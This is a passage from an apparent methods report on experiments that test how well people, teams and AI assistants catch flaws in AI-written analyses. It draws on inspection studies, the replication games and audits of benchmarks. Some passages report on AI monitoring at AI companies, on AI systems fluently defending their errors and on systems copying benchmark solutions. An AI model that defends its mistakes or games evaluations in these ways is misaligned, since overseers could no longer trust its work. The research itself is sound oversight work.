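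The developers asked what would happen if one type of inspection turned out to be too slow or too expensive. To limit the risk to the project, the researchers agreed in advance to drop any type that did badly, as medical researchers do when a treatment is failing, and used the simulation to work out how soon they could judge. They dropped three types at the beginning of 1995 because single reviewers were finding too little, and the two types with repairs between inspections disrupted the authors' schedules without finding more. Participants could also withdraw at any time without consequences, though none did.

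The researchers dropped three types early, which protected the product but made the comparisons harder to interpret. Inspections found a median of 18 defects per thousand lines in the first three months and 10 afterwards, perhaps because the developers could test later code more thoroughly before submitting it. The dropped types have no results from most of the later period, so a simple average makes them look better than they were.

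Teams of two found more defects than single reviewers, but teams of four found no more than teams of two. Splitting four people into two pairs, or a pair into two individuals, did not change how many defects they found. Repairs between the two inspections also made no difference once the researchers compared inspections from the same period. The work required rose with the total number of reviewers.

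The researchers could not calculate catch rates because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. They tried to estimate the total from the overlap between reviewers' lists, since two people who find mostly the same defects have probably found most of them. The method failed because reviewers often found completely different defects.

This makes it puzzling that the experiment did not show teams of four finding more defects than pairs. Their members found about as many defects each as the members of pairs, and rarely the same ones, so a team of four should have found about twice as many. Porter and colleagues point out that larger teams rejected more of their members' reports at the meeting, and suggest that some of these reports may have been correct. They did not check, because they classified only the problems that teams accepted at the meeting. It is also possible that teams of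 four did find more defects but the experiment was too small to show it.

About 30% of the defects first came up at the meeting, compared with about 5% in an earlier study by Votta, one of the Lucent researchers, of design inspections. Design reviewers may prepare more thoroughly, which would leave fewer defects to find at the meeting. But every inspection in the Lucent experiment included a meeting, so the experiment doesn't show whether the reviewers would have found the same defects by searching for longer.

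**Elapsed time.** Larger teams did not take longer to arrange. The median wait between an author's request and the meeting was about 10 working days for most types of inspection, but 20 when two teams of two met separately with repairs in between. The 20-day figure comes from only four inspections, but Porter and Votta traced the delay to the difficulty of scheduling the second meeting. A study that asks its teams to meet repeatedly may also lose weeks to scheduling.

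### What explained the variation

The results varied widely even among inspections of the same type. A follow-up paper, *Understanding the Sources of Variation in Software Inspections* (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997), modelled the number of defects found in each inspection. The size of the code, its function within the compiler and the presence of two particular reviewers explained about half of the variation. According to Porter and Votta, team size, number of teams and repairs together explained only 3%. Team size had no significant effect (p = 0.6) once the model included the code and the reviewers.

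The two reviewers accounted for about 18% of the variation and team size for less than 1%, based on the sums of squares in the follow-up. One of them, "Reviewer F", never happened to inspect code alone, which may partly explain why single reviewers did badly.

The model's figure of one half is probably too high, because the researchers chose its variables from a longer list by seeing which fitted the 88 inspections best. Picking two of 11 reviewers this way will exaggerate their importance. The researchers also could not separate the function of the code from its author or from the stage of the project. Still, the gap between 50% and 3% is so wide that it would probably remain in a more careful analysis.

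Elapsed time was harder to explain. The best model in the January 1997 draft of the follow-up accounted for about 25% of the variation, mainly through who the author was, because the author had to schedule the meeting. Porter and Votta later reported that the author and certain reviewers accounted for 36% of the variation. They also found that workload and deadlines mattered more than the people and the type of inspection combined.

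### Larger teams and AI outputs

The Lucent result suggests that not every additional reviewer noticeably raises the catch rate. A second reviewer probably helped, but the third and fourth made no visible difference, and who the reviewers were mattered more than how many there were. An institution that assigns six people to review a report may catch few more problems than it would with two good reviewers.

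Boodoo and colleagues would reply that larger teams must find more on average, and that experiments miss the difference because they are too small. In their simulation, an experiment with five teams of two and five teams of four failed to detect a real difference 42% of the time, and one with ten of each failed 4% of the time. Lucent had more than ten of each, with 26 single-team inspections by two reviewers and 13 by four, but the 4% figure may not apply there because the simulated teams all inspected equivalent documents, whereas the Lucent code varied greatly in size and difficulty. The simulation also left out meetings, where a team can lose what its members have found. In the example study, every team reviews the same 20 analyses, which removes the variation between documents that made the Lucent results so hard to interpret.

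The experiment also provides little evidence about the effect of extra time. No reviewer spent a week on 300 lines, so critics can accept Lucent's findings on team size and still argue that more hours would raise the catch rate.

Larger teams may help more with AI outputs than they did at Lucent, where the reviewers were all developers with similar backgrounds reading short pieces of code. An AI-written analysis of a drug trial contains code, statistics and medical claims, and few people can check all three well, so a third or fourth member may bring knowledge the team would otherwise lack.

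Other differences point the opposite way. The programmer who wrote the Lucent code attended the meeting, could explain what each part was for, and had to fix whatever the reviewers found. An AI system can answer questions too, but it may defend a mistake as fluently as it explains correct work, and the whole team will hear the same defence. AI-written reports can also be as polished where they are wrong as where they are right. Reviewers who rely on clumsy writing or untidy code to decide where to look will then all lack the same clue, and adding people will help less than the pooling formula predicts.

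## Giving reviewers tools and AI assistance

Critics of short studies also point out that institutions give their reviewers better tools. Researchers who want to test whether this matters need to specify which software reviewers can use, because rerunning an analysis on the original data is a different job from only reading the report. They also have to decide whether reviewers may use an AI assistant, which is harder because experiments have produced conflicting results on whether an assistant helps.

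### Choosing the kit

For the data analyses in the example study, the most important tool is access to the raw data. A reviewer who has only the finished report cannot discover that the code dropped a fifth of the patients, however long she reads. With the data, she can count the patients before and after each step, so access raises the ceiling. *Static analysis* software scans code, without running it, for suspicious patterns such as a variable that the code defines but never uses. A careful reader could find most of these herself, so the software mainly raises the search rate. Tests, which run the code on inputs with known answers, can raise either the ceiling or the search rate. Web search lets a reviewer look up whether a statistical method suits this kind of data. Other packages need other tools. If an AI system had written a mathematical proof in a formal language, a *proof checker*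 could confirm that every step follows from the earlier ones, but it could not confirm that the system had proved the theorem it was asked to prove.

The reviewers' tools should also match those the institution uses. At AI companies, people already see very little of what AI systems do. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites figures from Anthropic, where AI monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and staff review about 50 of them. A study of such a company should let an AI monitor select which packages reach the reviewers, and count any flaws in the packages it holds back as missed.

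### A fixed kit or free choice

Researchers can give all participants the same set of tools or let them choose their own. A fixed set is better for the main comparison. With free choice, teams will differ in software as well as in time and size, and the best-equipped teams may be those that would have done well anyway. Free choice is closer to professional practice, however, and avoids the objection that the researchers picked poor tools. Researchers who use a fixed set can ask professional reviewers to propose it and let pilot participants request additions. If the budget allows, a few extra teams with free choice would show whether the fixed set held people back.

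Lone reviewers and teams should have the same tools. If only the six-hour teams had an AI assistant, the two conditions in the example study would differ in three ways instead of two. To test the assistant itself, researchers have to give it to half the lone reviewers and half the teams, and give the rest only the ordinary tools.

A reviewer or an AI assistant with web access might find the list of flaws online, perhaps in the preregistered scoring rules, so the researchers should keep that part of the plan sealed until the study ends.

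Everyone also needs the same amount of training. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) trained all participants for 80 minutes, with practice cases, before sending those with and without an AI assistant to separate rooms. Practice packages should contain flaws unlike those in the study, or the training will teach people what to look for. Researchers shouldn't expect too much from training, though. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that peer reviewers in controlled trials found only a quarter to a third of the errors inserted into manuscripts, and that training helped little.

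### The replication games

The replication games are the closest existing test of AI assistance for review teams. In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur and colleagues describe seven events held between February and November 2024. They randomly grouped 288 researchers into 103 teams whose members preferred the same statistical software (Stata or R), then randomly assigned each team to one of three conditions.

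Each team spent its seven hours on one of twelve published studies. The organisers knew of coding errors in these studies but had not disclosed them, so neither the teams nor ChatGPT could look them up. Some errors were in data preparation, such as an incorrect merge of two datasets. Others were mismatches between the code and the article's description of it.

Every team received the article and the original data and code. After the pilot event, teams also received pictures of the results to reproduce. The last task was to propose two robustness checks, which are extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up. The 33 human-only teams could not use AI tools, and the 35 AI-assisted teams could use only ChatGPT. The 35 AI-led teams were not allowed to read the article or look at the data and code themselves. If ChatGPT failed to run an analysis, they could run only code it had provided.

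| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Average time to reproduce them, if successful | 82 min | 93 min | 180 min |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |
| Teams with two good robustness checks | 88% | 86% | 63% |

The AI-assisted teams reproduced the results about as often as the human-only teams but found fewer than half as many major errors. They did not raise significantly more false alarms. The experiment doesn't show why they found fewer errors, but Brodeur and colleagues suggest that teams with ChatGPT may have shifted some of the responsibility to it. In focus groups the following spring, when they already knew the main results, AI-assisted participants said that ChatGPT had sped up their work. They had given it small jobs, such as locating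 files and writing routine code, and said that subtle errors still required human expertise.

The gap is also less certain than it looks from the averages, because the number of major errors found varied greatly between teams. The unadjusted difference is barely significant (p = 0.049), though it becomes clearer after adjusting for the paper, team size and members' academic positions (p = 0.006). Human-only teams using Stata found significantly more major errors than any other group, but each event had one Stata paper and one R paper, so this may be due to the papers rather than the software. AI-assisted teams also missed only about four percentage points more of the known errors than human-only teams, which could easily be chance.

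The teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are far behind the AI systems of 2026. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested two newer systems, Claude Code and Codex, on 221 tasks from 54 papers and concluded that such agents are starting to carry out established analyses reliably. The 37% reproduction rate is therefore out of date. But reproducing a result is easier than finding errors in it, so the newer test doesn't show how many major errors a team with a current assistant would find.

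Nobody monitored whether the AI-led teams obeyed the rules; the organisers relied on their integrity. All participants became co-authors of the paper however well they did, and they were not paid. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that this may have reduced effort, although it also gave people less reason to cheat.

A seven-hour session is much longer than usual but too short for people to become skilled with an unfamiliar assistant. AI-assisted teams with more AI experience seemed to find errors faster, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). A study lasting several weeks could measure whether the disadvantage shrinks with practice.

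### What the tools catch without people

The games had no condition in which ChatGPT worked alone. In the AI-led teams, people still wrote the prompts, uploaded the files and struggled with failed code, under rules that people would be unlikely to choose for themselves. The results therefore can't show what, if anything, people added to the AI. To measure this, a study needs a *tools-alone baseline*, in which the researchers run the kit on every package without reviewers and score its reports by the same rules as the reviewers' reports.

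Suppose the example study produced these results for the ten flawed analyses:

| Who reviewed the analyses | Flaws caught |
|---|---|
| Teams with ordinary tools | 5 |
| Teams with ordinary tools and an AI assistant | 7 |
| The full kit alone | 6 |
| The first and third rows, pooled afterwards | 8 |

Without the last two rows, the researchers would report that the assistant raised the catch rate from 50% to 70%. The third row shows that the assisted teams caught only one more flaw than the kit could catch alone. The fourth row works like a nominal team. People and software working separately would have caught eight flaws between them, one more than they caught together. The time somebody spends sorting the pooled list counts here too.

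People often add little to a good AI system. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), CriticGPT, a model that looks for mistakes in AI outputs, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining human and AI judgements was only 0.4 percentage points more accurate than using the AI's alone. The people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the items, which left little room to improve on the AI's accuracy.

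The strength of the baseline depends heavily on how the researchers run the AI. In the test by Litvak described earlier, the worst system caught 30 of the 100 planted errors, while all the systems together caught 93. A team that caught 60% of the flaws would look impressive compared with the worst system but redundant compared with all of them combined. A chatbot on its own is probably too weak a baseline. The organisers of a large AI conference built a review system that worked in several stages and could run code and search the web, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that it caught significantly more planted errors than the underlying model.

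For the example study, the baseline should have the same model, data and software as the assisted teams. The person who writes its instructions should not have seen the flaws. Answers vary from run to run, so the researchers should run it several times on each analysis and report both the average run and the list pooled across runs. Extra runs help less if they make the same mistakes. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a panel of nine AI judges whose errors overlapped so much that it was worth about two independent votes.

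### When people consult the model they are checking

Comparison with the AI alone is especially important when reviewers ask a model to help them judge its own answers. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran two such experiments in *Confirmation bias*. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first guess, questioned an OpenAI model freely and answered again. The researchers told participants in the instructions that the model was usually right, and it correctly answered three of each person's four questions.

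Talking to the model raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers. Half the participants also read arguments the model wrote for both answers. They scored 73%, not significantly better than the others' 69%, although they did better on the questions the model got wrong.

Participants overcame the model's mistakes in 72 of 192 cases. In 20 of these, the model gave the right answer when they asked it during the session. In 40, they got it to contradict itself, worked out the answer from separate facts, or both. Asking the right questions can therefore expose an error, but this is harder with a model that is consistently wrong.

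The second experiment is closer to the longer studies critics want. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers answered 48 questions, spending about 20 minutes researching each question on the web, or 16 hours in total. They all saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning. Half also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 wrote to help them check its answer. People with the list scored 73%, people without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. Another ten people, who could search the web but had no AI help, also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106, but two others scored below 60%.

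The freelancers' research also made them more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people who confirmed some of GPT-4's claims took this as support for its conclusion. A reviewer who verifies six correct sentences in a report might therefore trust a seventh that is wrong.

Web access and 16 hours of work did not produce better answers than trusting GPT-4, but this doesn't show that tools and time are useless. Experts judged that only about 40% of GPT-4's research questions were likely to help a non-expert, so the list may have been a poor tool. Participants also spent only about 20 minutes on each question, working alone in fields they didn't know.

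### A more favourable result

Worledge and colleagues found a clear benefit from a different kind of assistant. In their study, 66 law students reviewed debt-collection cases in which the defendant had not responded and the creditor wanted the court to rule in its favour. Each student checked 12 cases against seven legal requirements, with up to ten minutes per case. About half the students had an assistant built on GPT-4.1, a later model than the ones in the replication games. It recommended a decision on each requirement and highlighted the supporting passages in the case file.

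Assisted students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took 26% less time. Much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. They also caught more defects on some requirements, noticing 94% of the cases where the request to the court did not match the original complaint, compared with 61% for unassisted students, though there were only 18 such cases. Assisted students were more accurate than the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements, but the margins were small and Worledge and colleagues did not find them significant, so it is less clear that the students improved on the assistant than that it helped them.

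The task suits this kind of help because the files averaged 55 pages and the answer was often a date or an amount somewhere in them. Finding the passage takes minutes, while checking a highlighted quotation takes seconds. Participants in the *Confirmation bias* experiments couldn't check GPT-4's answers this quickly, because they had to find the evidence themselves. Checking a data analysis for missing patients falls somewhere in between. An assistant could point to the line of code that drops them, but the reviewer would still have to decide whether the analyst had a good reason.

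Newer models do not guarantee a benefit either. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 items, including suspicious conversations and unsafe plans by AI agents, and took the most common answer among three people. Without help, these groups were right on 62.5% of the items. With two kinds of AI assistance, the figures were 61.7% and 64.5%. But on the items that the AI got wrong, the groups' accuracy fell from about 36% without assistance to about 21% with it. The researchers did not randomise who received assistance, so other differences may have contributed to the drop. If the assistance caused it, it made people worse at correcting the AI's mistakes, which is what institutions employ human reviewers to do.

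The example study should therefore score flaws that the assistant misses separately from those it finds. Results may also depend on when reviewers see the AI's opinion. Shi and colleagues propose testing assistants that show evidence without a verdict, and asking people for their own judgement before showing them advice. In the example study, each reviewer could submit a first list of flaws before opening the assistant. Lone reviewers have an hour in total, so their version of this step would need to leave enough time for the rest of the review.

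An assistant based on the same model that wrote the analyses may overlook the mistakes that model tends to make. Using a different company's model may help, but it doesn't make the assistant an independent reviewer. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of two AI models from different companies, Sonnet and Gemini, overlapped more with each other than with people's errors.

### Keeping the kit constant

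An AI assistant can change while the study is running. Six versions of ChatGPT were available at different points in the nine months of the replication games, so teams at later events had different tools. Brodeur and colleagues checked whether the AI-led teams improved over that period. They saw no sign of improvement in error detection, and the gap in reproduction rates narrowed only slightly at the last event. Each event had so few teams that they could have missed a moderate change.

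Researchers should choose a model version that the provider promises to keep available, or run a model on their own computers. They also need to keep its instructions and settings fixed. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) describes AI reviewers that found coding bugs in data analyses that human reviewers had not mentioned. When the AI reviewers were given extra instruction files, their reports shifted towards problems with the statistical method. Updating such a file halfway through a study could change which flaws the teams catch, even if the model stayed the same. Researchers cannot stop web pages from changing, but they can save the ones that participants open.

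A better model will probably appear before a long study ends. Switching everybody to it would mix its effect with the effects of anything else that changed over those weeks, and switching only the teams that haven't started could favour one condition. The original participants should finish with the old model, while the researchers run the new one alone on the same 20 analyses, which costs little. If it catches nine flaws where the old model caught six, readers will know that the results for AI-assisted teams are out of date. The comparison between people with ordinary tools would still be valid.

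If the new model is so much better that nobody would use the old one, the researchers can add a second round, with new participants randomly assigned to every condition, and report the two rounds separately. They need the same plan in case the provider withdraws the old model early. They should preregister what would trigger a second round, so that they can't add one because the first results were disappointing.

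### Recording which checks reviewers ran

Reviewers can have every tool they need and still not use the right one. In the coding study described earlier, most participants who missed a silent defect had run only generic checks that could not reveal it. Experimenters therefore need to record which checks participants ran, as well as which tools they opened.

Before the study begins, the researchers should write down at least one check that would expose each flaw. For the analysis that loses a fifth of its patients, one such check is to compare the number of patients before and after the merge. Afterwards, someone who doesn't know the condition can go through the records of each team that missed the flaw and classify what happened. Suppose ten teams missed it:

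| What happened | Teams |
|---|---|
| Nobody compared the numbers | 6 |
| Somebody did, but overlooked the drop or thought it was harmless | 3 |
| Somebody recognised the flaw, but the team left it out of its report | 1 |

The six teams that never made the comparison might benefit from more time or from an assistant that suggests it. Neither would necessarily help the three teams that saw the numbers and misjudged them, because they needed someone who knows how many patients a trial normally loses. The last team needed a better way of handling disagreement. If the researchers recorded only that all ten teams had the data and the software, they could not tell these cases apart. Reviewers will sometimes use a check that the researchers had not thought of to find a flaw, and the researchers should add that check to the list.

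Software can do most of the recording automatically, saving each command, test result, search and message to the AI assistant, with the time. Brodeur and colleagues collected the ChatGPT conversations, and Recchia and colleagues had the freelancers record their screens. Conversations alone would not be enough for the example study, because they don't cover what teams without AI checked. The AI reviewer in *Counting the Bandages* could see only one line of a company's accounts at a time, so a list of its lookups is a nearly complete record of its checks. A full recording of a person's screen shows only what was displayed, and she may not have noticed a revealing number on it. The researchers should therefore also ask some participants to explain their decisions soon afterwards.

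Recording should not create extra work for reviewers who report a flaw. *Bias in the Loop* reports that, in the experiment with 2,784 participants mentioned earlier, having to type in the right figure was enough to discourage corrections. A bonus for accuracy made no meaningful difference. The example study already requires reviewers to explain each flaw, which makes rejecting an analysis more work than accepting it. To balance this, the form could ask for an equally long explanation of every acceptance, including which checks the reviewer relied on.

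## Collecting flaws that arose in real work

Researchers running the example study need ten flawed analyses. They can plant errors in sound analyses, or they can collect *natural flaws*, which an AI system produced in ordinary work. Critics can dismiss a planted error as unrealistic, but not an error that a company once relied on. But natural flaws take longer to collect, and researchers can never be sure they know about every flaw in a package.

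### Where to look

The easiest natural flaws to find are in AI outputs that somebody later corrected or withdrew, or that failed in use. In February 2026, OpenAI published its AI system's attempts at the ten problems of First Proof, a test that uses unpublished research mathematics. *Our First Proof submissions* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the company at first thought the attempt at problem 2 was probably correct, but changed its mind after reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis. This kind of error suits a review study because competent people have already overlooked it.

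Researchers can also commission a deep audit, which checks old outputs far more thoroughly than anyone did at the time. In mathematics, a deep audit can involve rewriting a proof in a formal language so that a proof checker can verify it. For *An equidistribution conjecture for quotient-closed and submodule-closed subcategories* (2026), an AI model spent eight days rewriting nearly the whole paper this way. On the second day, the work exposed gaps in two arguments, which several independent AI reviews had missed. For a data analysis, a second analyst could redo the work from the raw data without looking at the AI's code, then compare the results.

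Like the undisclosed errors in the replication games, errors from a deep audit have the advantage that nobody outside the project has read about them. But the researchers have to immediately tell anyone who still relies on the output, so they should audit analyses that are no longer in use.

### The benchmark audits of 2026

Recent audits of three benchmarks (sets of problems for measuring what AI systems can do) show how many errors can survive expert review and what eventually exposes them. Most of the problems come from human work, so they are not packages in the sense used here.

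FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains several hundred difficult mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. A May 2026 notice in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* says that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that a human review would follow. In June, Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026). That was 42% of the original 350. An earlier estimate had put the error rate at 7% to 10%, according to a second-hand report in Value the Markets' *Epoch AI Revises FrontierMath Benchmark After Identifying Errors*. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes the errors as small but critical. AI systems scored higher on the corrected version, but their ranking stayed much the same.

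SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems from real software projects. An AI system writes a fix for each, and hidden tests check whether it works. When OpenAI assembled the set in 2024, three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems to remove flawed ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a later review, in which at least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. Another team rechecked any issue they raised. At least 59.4% of these problems were flawed. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so a correct fix that used a different name would fail.

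The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were those that o3 often failed. The audit did not cover the other 362 of the 500 problems, and the flawed ones it found make up 16% of the full set. Choosing problems this way also favours finding tests that are too strict, because they make correct solutions fail. A test that lets wrong code pass may never look suspicious.

OpenAI then recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. OpenAI says that software collected the tasks from the history of real projects, but doesn't say who reviewed them. An automatic filter examined the 731 public tasks, along with AI systems' attempts at them, and flagged 286. AI agents investigated those 286 in depth, and a researcher made the final judgements, classifying 200 as broken (27% of the 731). Separately,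 five engineers reviewed each of the 286 and classified 249 as broken (34%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes another audit, of the whole set, which put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15% to 24%. The definitions partly explain the gap, since a task whose test lets wrong code pass is broken but not unsolvable.

Researchers can use these tests to find packages, because an AI-written fix that passed a test known to be too lax may still be wrong but will look finished to a reviewer. Researchers can also copy how OpenAI chose where to look. Several AI systems could analyse the same patient data, and experts could examine the analyses whose results disagree.

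### From candidate to scored item

Suppose a hospital has withdrawn an AI-written analysis because the patient numbers didn't add up. Before the analysis can go into the example study, two or three experts should independently confirm that it is wrong. They should examine it before reading the hospital's complaint, which might otherwise lead them to check only the patient numbers. The engineers who reviewed SWE-Bench Pro likewise formed their own judgement before seeing the automatic analysis.

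In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent exercise of this kind. They gave ten new research problems to four AI systems and recruited 30 mathematicians to assess the 39 proofs the systems produced. Two or three specialists judged each proof without knowing which system had written it. They could ask one another to clarify the mathematics but had to reach their own verdicts, which the editors then combined.

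Experts will not always be able to say whether a candidate is wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, examined reviews of ten results that an OpenAI model had proved, and distinguished four outcomes:

- A confirmed error is a false statement, an invalid inference or something else that the reviewer can demonstrate.
- An unresolved gap is a necessary step without enough justification for anyone to verify it.
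- An expository omission is a missing explanation that a reader could supply without changing the claim.
- Verification is incomplete if nobody has checked deeply enough to judge.

Only analyses with a confirmed error should count as flawed in the example study. Researchers should leave out analyses with an unresolved gap or incomplete verification, because they couldn't tell whether a reviewer who objected was right. For example, one assessment of one of the ten OpenAI results recommended minor revisions and another recommended major ones, but neither identified an error, so researchers couldn't score a package like that.

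**Severity.** The experts also need a test for grading the flaws. When referees were unsure whether an error was minor or major, Abouzaid and colleagues asked them whether they would trust a mathematician in the field to fix it without reviewing the correction. If so, the error was minor. Similarly, an error in a data analysis would be minor if the analyst could repair the code without anyone needing to recheck the conclusion. Some errors leave the conclusion intact. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that an AI system found an unjustified step in a published proof, repaired it and recovered the same result. An error like this may not meet the definition of a flaw, so the experts should record separately whether the step is wrong and whether the conclusion still holds.

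Reviewers need the analysis as it stood before anyone corrected it, without later comments, file versions or correction notices, because these could reveal the flaw. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI systems, dropped SWE-Bench Pro after finding that some systems had copied solutions from the projects' histories. Some outputs also reveal their own flaws. Several First Proof submissions included statements that they were incomplete, which would leave a reviewer with little to find.

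An AI assistant may have seen a collected flaw during training. OpenAI checked for this in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three AI models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per problem. All three reproduced details of some problems or their fixes word for word, and the Google model did so for one problem when given only its identification number. Researchers can question their own assistant in the same way, although an assistant that reproduces no details may still have seen the flaw.

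An assistant with web search can also find help that the researchers didn't know existed. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* describes a model that solved an unpublished problem, apparently after finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. Researchers should have the assistant search for each package's topic before the study begins. Abouzaid and colleagues kept their problems secret before the test by using AI services that promised not to store them. But they published the proofs and referee reports on 10 June 2026, so an assistant with web search could now look up the verdicts. Human reviewers may also have heard of a flaw beforehand. Researchers can ask them after the review and, under a preregistered rule, exclude the results of those who had.

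**Matched sound packages.** The sound analyses should resemble the flawed ones in topic, length and age, or reviewers may learn to spot the flawed ones by appearance. Different AI systems' answers to the same question make good matches. On a First Proof problem about random processes, all three referees considered one system's proof essentially flawless. Another system claimed a complete proof but misquoted a known theorem, treating a property that holds almost everywhere as if it held everywhere. The editors thought a non-expert would struggle to isolate this error. Each reviewer should see only one of the two proofs, because comparing them would point to the error.

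Sound packages need as much checking as flawed ones. If three of the ten "sound" analyses have flaws that nobody has noticed, a team that reports all three will appear to have a false alarm rate of at least 30%. A quick check may miss such flaws. Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* notes that the First Proof referees met for two days, whereas a typical proof takes half a year or more to review, and that some answers were on the borderline of passing.

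### The flaws nobody has found

Researchers can score only flaws that somebody has already found, which is the main weakness of natural flaws. Flaws that are easier to find are more likely to be known, so the measured catch rate will usually be too high. Suppose the packages contain 30 flaws and the researchers know about 25 of them. A team that catches 20 of the known flaws and none of the others will score 80%, but its true catch rate is 67%.

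How people first found the flaws can also bias the comparison between short and long reviews. If casual readers noticed most of them within minutes, the lone reviewers will probably notice them too, which leaves the teams little room to do better. If finding them took a week with special software, the lone reviewers will miss almost all of them, and the short-session objection will look stronger than it should. Researchers should collect both kinds and report a catch rate for each.

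*Capture–recapture*, which the Lucent researchers tried without success, uses the overlap between reviewers' lists to estimate how many flaws are missing. Biologists use it to count animals, and *Defect Management Strategies in Software Development* (2012) describes its use in software inspection. Suppose two teams independently audit the same packages. One finds 20 flaws and the other finds 15, with 10 in common. The second team found half of the first team's flaws. If it found half of all the flaws, its 15 must be half of the total:

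estimated total = (20 × 15) / 10 = 30

The teams found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain undiscovered. The estimated total is sensitive to chance. An overlap of eight flaws would have put it at about 38, and an overlap of 12 would have put it at 25.

The bigger problem is that both teams may have the same blind spots. The formula assumes that the second team is as likely to find a flaw the first team missed as one it found. This fails when some flaws are harder to find than others, for the same reason that the pooling formula does. Suppose that there are really 60 flaws, and that the teams find these numbers on average:

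| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the packages | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Found by the first team | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Found by the second team | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| Found by both | 9.6 | 0.3 | 9.9 |

The totals are almost the same as before, so the formula again gives about 30, half the true number. Almost all the flaws in the overlap are easy ones, so it provides little information about the hard ones.

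*Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes more elaborate versions of the method, which allow for differences between flaws, between reviewers, or both. These versions need more data. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) puts the minimum for a usable estimate at four inspectors. No version can count flaws that none of the reviewers had a chance of finding. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, for example, the agents and the engineers examined only the 286 tasks that the filter had flagged, so the overlap between their findings could not show how many of the other 445 tasks were broken.

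The estimate can also be too high if the teams look for different things, because they will then find few of the same flaws. But when two teams have similar training and use similar methods, researchers should treat 30 as a minimum. It would help if one team read the code while the other rebuilt the analysis from the raw data, since they would be less likely to miss the same flaws.

### Reports of flaws that are not on the list

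Some of the flaws participants report will be real but missing from the ground truth. Two experts who did not help compile the ground truth should judge every reported flaw that is not in it, again without knowing which condition the report came from. If they disagree, a third expert should decide. Researchers can mix in a few claims they already know to be true or false to see how reliable these experts are.

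The experts need to check every claim against the original files. Sienicki and Sienicki describe an audit that reported an error in one of the OpenAI proofs. The formula used an overbar to distinguish the probability of failure from the probability of success, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The objection was plausible for the altered formula but did not apply to the original, and the revised audit withdrew it. Similarly, a participant's software in the example study could misread a column of dates. Reporting the resulting error would count as a false alarm, unless the researchers had damaged the file when they prepared the package.

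Some claims will remain undecided. Researchers should count them as neither catches nor false alarms in the main analysis, then check whether the result would change if they were all right or all wrong.

Adding confirmed new flaws to the list can also exaggerate the difference between groups. Suppose a team catches six of the ten listed flaws and a lone reviewer catches four, a gap of 20 percentage points. The team also finds real flaws in three supposedly sound analyses, which the lone reviewer accepted. If the researchers add these to the list, the team's catch rate becomes 9 out of 13 (69%) and the reviewer's 4 out of 13 (31%), so the gap grows to 38 points. The team deserves some credit for the new flaws. But new flaws are added only if a participant finds them, and people with six hours have more opportunity to do so than people with one.

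The main comparison should therefore use the original list, and the results for the longer list should be reported separately. However, the three analyses should no longer count as sound for anyone, because the team's correct reports would otherwise count as false alarms. Both false alarm rates would then be calculated from seven analyses instead of ten.

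## Planting flaws with the reviewers' tools in mind

Natural flaws can take months to find and confirm, whereas researchers can make a *planted flaw* in an afternoon by putting an error into a sound analysis. They know exactly what they changed, and they can make as many flaws as they need, of any kind. However, their choice of flaws can determine the experiment's result in advance.

Suppose the planter makes the code use a variable before defining it. Static analysis software will flag this within seconds, whether the reviewer has one hour or six, so a study full of such flaws measures the software. If the planter instead throws out every flaw that any tool reports, the tools will appear useless, but only because of that selection.

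### How the mix changes the score

A flaw is *tool-visible* if the reviewers' standard tools flag it when run as usual, and *tool-silent* if they don't. The undefined variable is tool-visible. The merge that loses a fifth of the patients is probably tool-silent if reviewers have only ordinary software, because the code runs normally and only someone who knows the trial can tell that the missing patients should be there.

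If v is the share of flaws that are tool-visible, the overall catch rate is

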